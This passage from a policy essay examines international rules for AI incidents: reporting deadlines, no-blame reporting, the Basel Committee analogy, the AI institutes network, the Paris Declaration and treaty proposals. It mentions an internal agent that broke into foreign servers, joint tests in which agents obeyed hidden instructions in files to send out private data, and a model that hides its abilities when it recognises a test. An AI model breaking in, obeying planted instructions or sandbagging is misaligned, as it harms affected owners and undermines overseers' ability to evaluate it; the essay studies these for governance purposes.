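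In the Medicare breach, a 72-hour reporting deadline would have brought OpenAI's warning forward by almost four weeks, and California's deadline by about two. Neither would have shortened the longer delay before the company discovered the breach. A deadline that runs from discovery also gives a company a small reason not to look. The reporting duty therefore needs a second rule requiring developers to review the logs of agents with internet access within a fixed time, perhaps a week or two.

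A short deadline is reasonable only if the first report can be incomplete. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, for example, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month later. For an AI break-in, the early warning need only identify the computer, the time and the kind of access, which is enough for the owner to start checking. It doesn't have to explain why the agent broke in.

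In aviation, the state where an accident happened notifies everyone else because a crash is hard to miss, but with AI that state may be the last to know. The developer therefore has to warn both the owner of the affected computer and the developer's own government, which should pass the warning to the affected state. Sending it only through governments would be slow, and sending it only to the owner would leave officials unaware when several owners in one country were affected. Each state would also need a contact point that somebody watches around the clock, unlike the public inbox that OpenAI used.

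Under the Corfu Channel judgment, a state that knows of a danger coming from its territory has to warn those at risk. If incidents had to be reported to the host government, its officials could also no longer say they had been unaware. This is good for victims, but it gives host states a reason to resist a reporting duty. A treaty could make the duty easier to accept by stating that passing on a warning is not an admission of responsibility.

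### Does protecting reports protect the careless?

The main objection to no-blame reporting is that a company could escape penalties for its carelessness by reporting it. Broad immunity would allow this, but that risk should be weighed against the incidents companies keep quiet about when reporting would hurt them.

Suppose a developer finds that its agent has done $10 million of damage to a foreign company. If the developer reports the damage, the victim sues and recovers everything. If the developer says nothing and outsiders find out, it pays the $10 million plus a penalty for concealment. With a 20% chance of being found out, silence is cheaper on average unless the penalty is at least $40 million, because a fifth of $50 million is $10 million. Now suppose that courts cannot use the report, and that victims relying on other evidence win 60% of the time. Reporting then costs the developer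 $6 million on average, so a smaller penalty is enough to remove the financial advantage of silence.

| Chance that outsiders find out | Penalty needed if courts can use the report | Penalty needed if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $40 million | $20 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $2 million |

California and New York cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than the penalty needed in every case in the table. Raising the chance of discovery from 20% to 50% cuts the necessary penalty by $30 million, while legally protecting the report cuts it by at most $20 million. Helping outsiders recognise an agent's activity on their own servers may therefore increase reporting more than any legal protection would.

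Once a report exists, protection lowers the victim's chance of recovering the loss from 100% to 60%. But without the report, the victim would not hear of the intrusion 80% of the time, and so could not sue. A more serious worry is that protection could lead developers to take less care. In the earlier example, the developer still pays $4 million for monitoring if victims win 60% of the time. If protection lowered their success rate to 50%, monitoring would save the developer only $3.5 million, so the developer would not do it.

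Legal protection should cover the report and what staff tell investigators, but leave the logs and other underlying facts available to courts. Prosecutors and regulators could still act on evidence they obtained independently. There are precedents for such a narrow rule. Under NIS2, "the mere act of notification shall not subject the notifying entity to increased liability". A 2022 American law on cyber incidents keeps reports to the government out of evidence, but not records that a company would have made anyway.

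Near misses justify more generous treatment, because there is usually no victim to compensate and otherwise little reason to report. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and others about mistakes and dangerous situations, and it removes the names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for someone who broke a rule and reported it within ten days, but not if the breach was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident. The person must also have had a clean record for the previous five years. The same conditions applied to AI would protect an engineer who reported that a test had been connected to the internet by mistake, but not a company that ignored repeated warnings from its own staff.

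### Incidents with military value

Governments may also hide an incident because it reveals what their systems can do, or because they want to keep using a flaw that an agent discovered. Aviation and nuclear law largely avoid this problem by placing fewer obligations on armed forces. The Chicago Convention does not apply to military aircraft, and the nuclear convention leaves the reporting of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary.

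States may withhold evidence even about civilian accidents when their militaries are involved. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983, killing 269 people, the Soviet Union secretly recovered the flight recorders and kept them for almost ten years, a decision that no notification rule would have changed. ICAO first had to investigate without the recorders, and completed its second report only after Russia handed them over.

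A similar exemption for AI would be easier to abuse, because a company can use a model to write software while an intelligence agency uses the same model to probe a foreign network. A government could claim afterwards that an embarrassing test was military. The exemption should therefore depend on who was running the agent when the incident began. A developer testing its own model for its own purposes should have to report incidents even if it also has defence contracts.

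Military operators could still send a much less detailed warning. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Neither had to explain how its weapons worked. A message that an agent is out of control and is not part of an attack would likewise reveal little about the model. The receiving government might not believe the message, especially if the agent was still inside its networks, but it would know whom to call and could ask them to shut down the agent.

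## What can networks of national regulators do without a treaty?

Bank supervisors have known whom to call in each other's countries for decades through a regulatory network, although no treaty requires it. Since 2024, ten governments have been building a similar network for AI. It has produced useful tests, but few of its members have legal power over developers, and the banking network depends on its members having that kind of power over banks.

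### How officials cooperate across borders

The American legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter gave the best-known account of such networks in her 2004 book *A New World Order*. She argued that regulators, judges and legislators increasingly work directly with their foreign counterparts instead of going through diplomats. Regulators exchange information, help each other with enforcement and agree on common standards. Each then applies the standards at home using powers its own legislature gave it, so the network needs no powers of its own and parliaments don't have to ratify anything.

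Slaughter saw this as a way to govern cross-border problems without a world government. Pierre-Hugues Verdier was more sceptical in a 2009 article, *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*. Regulators answer to politicians and industries at home, so he expected networks to struggle when countries want different rules or can gain by cheating. The history of bank supervision partly supports both views.

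### A banking standard from agreement to peer review

In June 1974, German officials closed Herstatt, a failing bank, after other banks had paid it Deutsche marks that day but before they had received the dollars it owed them in New York. In response, the central bank governors of the leading Western economies and Japan set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision within months. The Committee's decisions have no legal force.

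The Committee is best known for its rules on capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. In December 2010 it published Basel III, which raised the minimum for common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, from about 2% to 4.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer loans count for less. Basel III also added a buffer of 2.5%, and a bank that dips into it has to restrict its dividends. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets therefore needs €7 billion of common equity to pay dividends freely.

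The Basel text did not bind any bank until national authorities acted. The European Union adopted its version as legislation in June 2013, and the American banking agencies issued theirs as regulations in July. Teams of officials from other member countries then compared those rules with the Basel text. In December 2014 they graded the United States "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The EU's rules met the standard fully in eight of fourteen areas. They received their lowest grade on derivatives, because the EU had exempted trades with many companies, pension funds and governments from an extra capital charge.

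The EU faced no consequence beyond publication of the grade, and it kept that exemption when it revised its rules in 2024. Switzerland and China were more responsive and amended their rules while the reviewers were still at work. The EU's exemption also did not prevent progress on the standard's main aim of raising bank capital. Common equity at large international banks rose from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% a decade later, though not all of the increase was due to Basel III, because investors and national regulators were also demanding more capital.

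The network also relied on pressure from its most powerful members. Before the first Basel capital standard of 1988, the United States and Britain agreed on a standard between themselves and signaled that they might apply it to foreign banks in their markets. This gave Japan, whose banks held less capital, a strong reason to negotiate.

### What the 2008 crisis showed

The financial crisis showed that countries can comply with a common standard that is badly designed. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate risk. In mid-2007 the British regulator allowed the mortgage lender Northern Rock to do so. This reduced the capital Northern Rock needed, and in July it announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. In September, after the bank had run out of short-term funding, its depositors queued to withdraw their money. Basel had no binding standard at the time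 for the risk of running out of such funding.

Cooperation among bank supervisors was weakest when countries had to share losses. When Iceland's banks collapsed in October 2008, Iceland protected deposits at home, and Britain used an anti-terrorism law to freeze the British assets of Landsbanki, one of the failed banks. Supervisors had spent decades agreeing on how to prevent bank failures, but they had not agreed on who would pay for a failure that crossed borders.

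Both problems could easily recur with AI. If every institute adopts the same test and the test misses a dangerous ability, they will all miss it. A shared standard needs regular revision and some independent tests alongside it.

### The network of AI institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. As the new name suggests, its mandate is fairly narrow. Members work on how to measure what AI systems can do, and leave governments to decide how to respond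 to the results.

The network was still active in late 2026, at least on testing methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a meeting in Seoul that summer where members discussed the difficulties of testing agents. The first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out about the same time. It advises outside evaluators on choosing existing tests, getting a model to perform at its best, and checking automated scores against human judgement. It does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, or the interpretation of results. These areas matter most for incidents like the Medicare breach, although members say they will turn to agents next.

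By November 2026 the network had published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in 2024. A second exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), tested models' safeguards in languages from Cantonese to Telugu. Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* notes that people who knew the languages caught errors in the automated scoring.

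The third exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the part on cybersecurity. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests in which a file or website contained a hidden instruction to send out private data. Human reviewers then judged whether each agent had behaved safely, as did two other models.

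| Result across nine languages | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour, larger model | 33% | 57% |
| Safe behaviour, smaller model | 14% | 35% |
| First judge model disagreed with humans | 15% | 36% |
| Second judge model disagreed with humans | 23% | 41% |

These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to complete it. The disagreements are more worrying for the network's own work, because a regulator cannot rely on automated scores if the judge is wrong about a third of the time. In one task the agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judge models classified the request as benign.

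### Which members can compel a developer?

The Basel Committee's members include supervisors who can order a bank to raise capital, while most of the AI institutes can only ask companies to cooperate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. The American institute belongs to a standards agency, not a regulator. South Korea has an AI law with modest penalties, but a ministry enforces it rather than the country's AI institute.

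The EU is the main exception. Since August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Australia may follow once its new AI safety regulator has powers. The US government can also compel developers, but it did not need the network for its June directive against Anthropic.

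This difference probably matters more than the lack of a treaty. A joint standard on supervising agents would currently have legal force in at most a few member countries. The network also has nothing like Basel's peer reviews, because its members have not yet agreed on a rule that reviewers could check governments against.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies made public promises about AI safety that went beyond test methods. The Élysée published their text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and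 Synthesia.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a slightly different count, naming only six states but ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

| Who promised | Firmer promises | Softer wording |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | Create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and publish findings that are not sensitive | "Recognize the value" of sharing information on serious incidents |
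| Governments | Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Recognise that laws need to clarify who answers for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Developers | Disclose known risks, and be able to shut down models under their control | Support independent evaluation "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |

The promise on shutdown is the most useful because it covers training and internal use, so it would apply to an agent like the one in the Medicare breach. The promise on independent evaluation is much weaker, since a developer can keep it without changing its practices. Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds little in a country without such standards.

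The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties and creates no body to check compliance. Stanciuc reports that the French safety organisation CeSIA complained about its lack of enforcement power. But a broken promise could have consequences under other laws. If a company publicly promised a shutdown mechanism and did not build one, an American state's attorney general could argue under consumer protection law that it misled customers. A court deciding what reasonable care requires might also consider what leading developers had promised. Both routes are uncertain, and neither applies to companies that never signed.

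### Tests and information instead of admissions

The governments in Paris acknowledged that the law on cross-border harm was unclear, but they still made their other promises because testing does not depend on who will be responsible for a future accident. The third joint exercise measured whether agents obey hidden instructions without addressing whether the developer, the deployer or the user should pay for any resulting harm. The published report identifies the models by letter instead of name. This makes it easier for developers to cooperate, but a hospital choosing an agent cannot tell which one to avoid.

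A network can go further and divide up the work of prevention, as bank supervisors have done. In 1975 the Basel Committee agreed on how a bank's home supervisor and the supervisors of the countries where it operated should share responsibility for supervising its foreign offices, without having to decide who had been at fault for Herstatt. The agreement left a gap, which became obvious in 1982 when Banco Ambrosiano's Luxembourg subsidiary failed and neither Italy nor Luxembourg accepted responsibility for it. The Committee revised the agreement in 1983.

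A network of AI regulators could copy this. The country where a developer works would supervise its training and internal tests, while the country where a product is in use would supervise the deployer. Each would tell the other what it found. The agreement would settle who has to look for problems and leave fault and payment to the courts.

However, sharing information carries some legal risk. If an institute tells a developer that its agent tends to break into servers, and the agent later does so, a victim's lawyer will want to use that warning as evidence. Developers may therefore cooperate less unless institutes keep some results confidential, as bank supervisors do, but then the public and other developers learn less.

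The Medicare breach showed the limits of the current network. The United States and Australia were both members, but OpenAI sent its warning to a public inbox. The network's published work covers evaluation rather than warnings, and no joint test covered OpenAI's internal agent.

### Where a network without a treaty fails

The network has no authority over companies in countries outside it, most importantly China. Institutes can download and test a Chinese model if its developer has released it openly, and the cybersecurity part of the third exercise used open models. But they cannot inspect how a developer in Hangzhou supervises its internal agents. Members with legal powers can set conditions for access to their markets, as the United States and Britain threatened to do with banks. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. Such conditions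 would not stop an agent that gets into a European server from a laboratory with no European customers.

Even inside the network, access to models depends on developers and their home governments. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share them with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official explained that "they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models.

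The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays an 11 October report that Washington had dropped the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at only 17 days, but the models were already on the market, so the British institute appears to have lost the chance to test them before release. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through such tests. A British law could require access before a model goes on sale in Britain, but Parliament could not stop the US government from ordering an American company to refuse.

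The network also leaves out most of the countries that use AI without building frontier models. Kenya is its only African member. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the documented role of every member in the three joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three. There is no record of Canada running one either, so wealth does not fully explain the pattern. The published records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

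This exclusion can make the tests worse as well as less fair. The judge models disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Most Telugu and Hindi speakers live in India, which is not a member. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This seems sensible for models already on the market, but for unreleased models, a larger group increases the risk of leaks and gives developers another reason to refuse access. The Basel Committee had only 13 member countries before the financial crisis, although more than 100 countries had adopted its first capital standard. It expanded to 27 members in 2009, after the crisis had made a small, mostly Western membership hard to defend.

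A large member can also stop cooperating. The United States helped lead the pilot test but did not take part in the third test. NIST (2026), the agency that houses the American institute, says the institute will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for rigorous measurement. That is normal for a national body, but it means American participation lasts only as long as the US government finds it useful.

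In banking, one large country's reluctance has gradually eroded the common standards. The Basel Committee wanted the last part of Basel III in force by January 2023. Once it was clear that American rules would be very late, the EU postponed its new rules on trading risk and Britain moved most of its package to 2027, partly so that their banks would not face stricter rules than their American competitors.

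The AI network would probably keep developing evaluation methods if the United States withdrew. The third exercise went ahead without the United States and used a version of a cybersecurity test that the American institute had built. In October, two days after the report that Britain would regain access, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced closer work between the British and Canadian institutes, including coordinated evaluations. But neither country could replace early access to the leading American models, and evaluation methods are much less useful to a government that can test models only after release.

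## What could a treaty require before responsibility is settled?

Unlike a regulatory network, a treaty can oblige its members to keep cooperating, and states can sign one before they agree on the details. They usually do this through a framework convention, which sets aims and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. The best-known examples are the conventions on the ozone layer and the climate. Governments adopted both while scientists were still unsure how much damage people were doing, and the results were very different.

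### The ozone and climate treaties

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. When governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, the danger looked smaller than it had a few years before. The US National Academy of Sciences had estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 16% in 1979 but only 2–4% in 1984. The convention set no limits on CFCs because negotiators could not agree on any. It committed its members to do research, share data and take unspecified "appropriate measures", and it set out a procedure for adopting protocols.

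Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. The cause was still uncertain when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Research flights produced clear evidence that CFCs were responsible only weeks afterwards. The protocol froze each rich country's consumption of five CFCs at its 1986 level, then required cuts that reached 50% by 1999. Officials could count consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, without working out whose CFCs had damaged which part of the ozone layer. Neither treaty makes anyone pay for the skin cancers that resulted from the damage.

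The members could also tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that bound all of them without new ratifications. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the five CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996.

The climate convention of 1992 had a similar structure and began with similar doubts. Two years earlier, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had thought scientists were unlikely to detect human-caused warming unmistakably for a decade or more. The convention aimed to avoid "dangerous" interference with the climate and required countries to report their emissions. The Kyoto Protocol added binding targets in 1997 but took effect only in 2005, without the United States. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1992.

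Cost probably explains more of the difference than the science, which improved in both cases and so cannot explain much. Companies found substitutes for CFCs fairly quickly, and US government estimates implied that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States more than it cost, even if the country acted alone. No large economy could replace coal and oil so cheaply. AI resembles CFCs in that a small number of companies in a few countries make the most important products. But it resembles fossil fuels in that governments expect it to affect most of the economy, and the leading states hope to gain from being ahead. A framework convention on AI could therefore stall after the first stage, as the climate convention did for years, so what it contains at the start matters a great deal.

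### A framework convention on AI

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, compare a framework convention with the more traditional approach of separate treaties on separate issues. They conclude that a convention, though imperfect, may be the most workable choice if it follows a "hybrid model", which combines a wide scope with specific duties from the start on issues where states already agree. Otherwise, they warn, it could be as ineffective as many earlier framework conventions. They also criticize most proposals for AI institutions for including little on treaty design and relying on loose analogies with existing bodies.

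Specific duties at the start matter more for AI than they did for ozone. The Vienna Convention could work with almost no specific duties because the Montreal Protocol followed within 30 months, but several generations of AI models can appear in that time. It is less clear what states already agree on. The United States and China want a channel for AI incidents but have not publicly defined an incident, and the governments that signed the Paris Declaration only recognised the value of sharing information about incidents. The best candidates for immediate duties are therefore modest, such as maintaining contact points, keeping logs and warning of break-ins.

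At the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called on states to explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). This fell short of a formal proposal, and Singapore does not seem to have published a draft since. Balakrishnan thought superpower rivalry and the money at stake made it too late to call for a halt. He asked instead for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on autonomous systems and ways to intervene when they go wrong. The same week, more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, supporting binding international oversight of frontier models.

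At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. Such a framework need not be a treaty. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so someone else will have to keep pressing member states to act.

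A year is a short time to negotiate a treaty, but it could be enough. States adopted the convention on early warning of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, and climate negotiators finished their text about 15 months after their first session. The Vienna Convention took more than three years. A short treaty on warnings and contact points might be ready by the end of 2027, but one that limits what developers may build almost certainly would not be.

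### Four proposals

Several more detailed designs already exist. Many begin with the amount of computation used to train a model, which engineers measure in floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. A developer whose training run passed a set amount of computation would have to accept audits of its model, information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Otherwise the developer could continue, which should make the treaty easier to accept than a general ban. The proposal does not cover liability.

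The pause is the hardest part to put into practice. Most institutes cannot even compel a developer to hand over a model, so each member state would have to pass a law giving its institute that power. The treaty would also have to settle whether foreign institutes could outvote the one in the developer's own country. The United States would probably refuse to join a treaty that allowed this, but without such a rule a country could protect its own companies.

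*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each country's rules on civilian AI met a common standard. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could stop exporting specialised chips to that country. The model comes partly from aviation, where ICAO audits how well states supervise their airlines, and partly from the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

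This arrangement would help companies and governments protect secrets, because international inspectors would mostly examine the national regulator, which would inspect the company. The disadvantage is that inspectors could overlook a regulator's reluctance to upset its most important company if the regulator looks good on paper. Trager and colleagues describe their approach as extending standards, licensing and liability to the global level. Victims would presumably still claim under national law, but a country might need adequate liability rules to get its certificate.

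The import ban would be difficult to apply. A customs officer can recognise a CFC refrigerator but can't tell whether a shirt's maker used an uncertified model to plan production. The members of the Montreal Protocol faced much the same problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics. In 1993 they decided that banning imports of such goods from non-members was not feasible. Limits on trade in chips and on the direct sale of AI services would be more realistic.

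In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much stricter draft, the *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic unless people first learn to control it. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The draft also bans some research, because better methods could make dangerous systems possible with less computation. If a country broke the rules or stayed out, members could respond with measures up to disabling or destroying its AI hardware.

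The draft has no compensation scheme, which fits its purpose, since nobody could compensate the victims of human extinction. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They thought the agreement would work technically if states adopted it at the time, but warned that progress in AI could make it less effective. AI has progressed considerably in the year since.

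The fourth design is the only one that states have adopted. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. States that join the convention must take measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also ensure "accountability and responsibility" for harmful effects, but the convention does not define who answers to whom. It requires accessible remedies for human rights violations only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already do. Each state must report on its measures within two years of joining. A conference of these states can make recommendations and help to settle disputes but cannot impose a penalty.

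The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, according to Eunews. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed in late October 2026 that 20 states and the European Union had signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the EU had ratified, in May 2026. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members.

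The convention excludes national defence altogether, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, though these must still respect international law. Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert quoted by SecurityWeek, called the convention's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubted anyone could enforce them. States can either apply the principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, while the EU will rely on its AI Act. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that unclear rules on the convention's scope are especially risky because private companies play such a large part in developing AI.

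The Medicare breach shows how the convention's exemption for research might work. The convention does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. An internal agent with internet access could easily reach somebody's medical records, so Australia would have a decent argument that the exemption did not apply. But even if the convention had been in force for both countries, the United States could have answered that it had chosen its own "appropriate measures" for private companies. The duty to exchange information would have been more useful to Australia because it also covers risks that arise in research, although states have to exchange such information only "as appropriate".

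| Proposal | Trigger | Main duty | Checking | Sanction | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | Training above a set amount of computation | Accept audits | Network of AI safety institutes | Pause in development | Not covered |
| Certification of countries (2023) | A country's rules fall below a common standard | Regulate civilian AI adequately | International audits of national regulators | Limits on trade | Left mainly to national law |
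| MIRI draft (2025) | Training computation and number of chips | Stop larger training runs, register chips | Tracking and inspection of chips | Trade limits, up to destroying hardware | Not covered |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Possible interference with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Manage risks and provide remedies | States' own reports | None | General duty of accountability |

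### Duties that start from a measurement

Under the conditional treaty and the MIRI draft, as under the Montreal Protocol, a duty begins when a number passes a limit. Inspectors can count chips or check how much computation a training run used, much as officials counted tonnes of CFCs. The duty exists before any harm occurs, so nobody has to show who caused what. Under the Council of Europe's convention, officials instead have to judge whether a system could interfere with human rights, so a government that doesn't want to act can conclude that the system poses no such risk.

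Such a duty would also make responsibility easier to settle later. If a treaty had required audits above a threshold, Australia could have relied on a clear obligation against the United States. A missed audit, like Uruguay's failure to give notice in the Pulp Mills case, is much easier to prove than carelessness in designing a test.

Causation would still be hard to prove. The auditors might have approved OpenAI's tests anyway, especially if they focused on the model and gave little attention to how staff monitored it.

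### Where measurable triggers fail

The most obvious difficulty is choosing the limit. Scholefield and colleagues found that the limits in proposed treaties vary by a factor of 10,000, from 10²¹ operations in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil to 10²⁵ in one by the campaign group PauseAI. The table gives a rough idea of what these limits mean, assuming that an H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at about 40% of its maximum speed.

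| Operations | Approximate cost of renting the chips | Earlier model of roughly this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | $1,400 | GPT-2 (2019) |
| 10²³ | $140,000 | GPT-3 (2020) |
| 10²⁴ | $1.4 million | Llama 2 (2023) |
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | GPT-4 (2023) |

The lowest limit would cover a student project, while the highest would affect only well-funded companies. Even a well-chosen limit would soon be out of date. In 2024 researchers associated with Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about an eighth as many in two years, and renting the chips would cost less than $2 million. A treaty with a fixed limit of 10²⁵ operations would not cover the later model.

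Miotti and Wasil propose that states meet at least once a year to revise the limit, but the computation needed would fall almost threefold between meetings. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think revisions may be necessary every couple of months. No treaty can go through ratification that often. The members could instead let a technical body change the number, or copy the two-thirds vote in the Montreal Protocol. Either would help, but as the limit falls, it also covers more companies and universities that pose little risk. Eventually it would cover so many projects that inspectors could not keep up, so the limit can probably delay the problem for several years but not solve it permanently.

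A threshold also does nothing about training that inspectors don't know about. Violations of the ozone treaty are easier to detect because CFCs escape into the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and air samples from South Korea and Japan later helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. Training a model releases nothing so distinctive. A run of 10²⁵ operations would keep 10,000 H100 chips busy for about a month and use about 14 megawatts, which is not unusual for a factory. The largest data centres use far more power and are much harder to hide.

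That is why MIRI's draft starts with chips. At the speed assumed above, a cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations, so a single cluster small enough to avoid registration is not very dangerous. However, 50 such clusters together could reach it in about five weeks. Training across distant sites is less efficient, and the draft would prohibit using small clusters to get round the limit, but someone would still have to detect this. Records of chip sales would help, but less with the many chips that companies bought before anyone kept such records.

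Small models can also do serious harm. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and transfer some of its abilities with a fraction of the computation. A specialised biological model may be dangerous without being large. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, addressed this by requiring reports on most models above 10²⁶ operations but lowering the threshold to 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological data. The lower threshold is sensible, but it requires legislators to know in advance which specialised models are dangerous. Many ordinary harms also have little to do with size. In Tran's medical chatbot example, the local firm could give patients bad advice with a model far below any threshold.

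Test results look like a better trigger because they concern what a model can do, but the tests are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a question can significantly change a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. They also describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A model that cannot answer difficult biology questions probably can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, but a model that answers them well may not be able to help either. Righetti prefers tests that would persuade a sceptical official, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts do better with the model's help.

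Miotti and Wasil would avoid waiting for such proof by requiring developers to show that a model is safe. Sachs defends the same shift in the burden of proof for drugs. The shift would matter most when tests are inconclusive, as they usually are now. Righetti's reasoning also depends on the model performing as well as it can during the test. A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do, in which case a poor score is not very reassuring.

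These problems are a good reason to combine triggers. A treaty could use training computation to identify which developers inspectors should visit first, and test results to help decide what happens next. A break-in could trigger a duty to warn, whatever the size of the model. Break-ins may be hard to detect, but this duty would not become outdated as training became cheaper.

### Should the first treaty deal with liability?

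States could exclude liability, leave it to a later protocol or include it from the beginning. Excluding it would make the treaty easier for countries that host frontier developers to accept, but the wording would need care. If the treaty only avoids creating new liability, victims keep whatever claims they already have under national law or the law of state responsibility. If it exempts anyone who follows its rules from liability, victims lose claims in return for protection that may not work. Developers will also argue in court that passing a treaty audit proves they took reasonable care. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care but not as a complete defence, and a treaty could expressly preserve that position.

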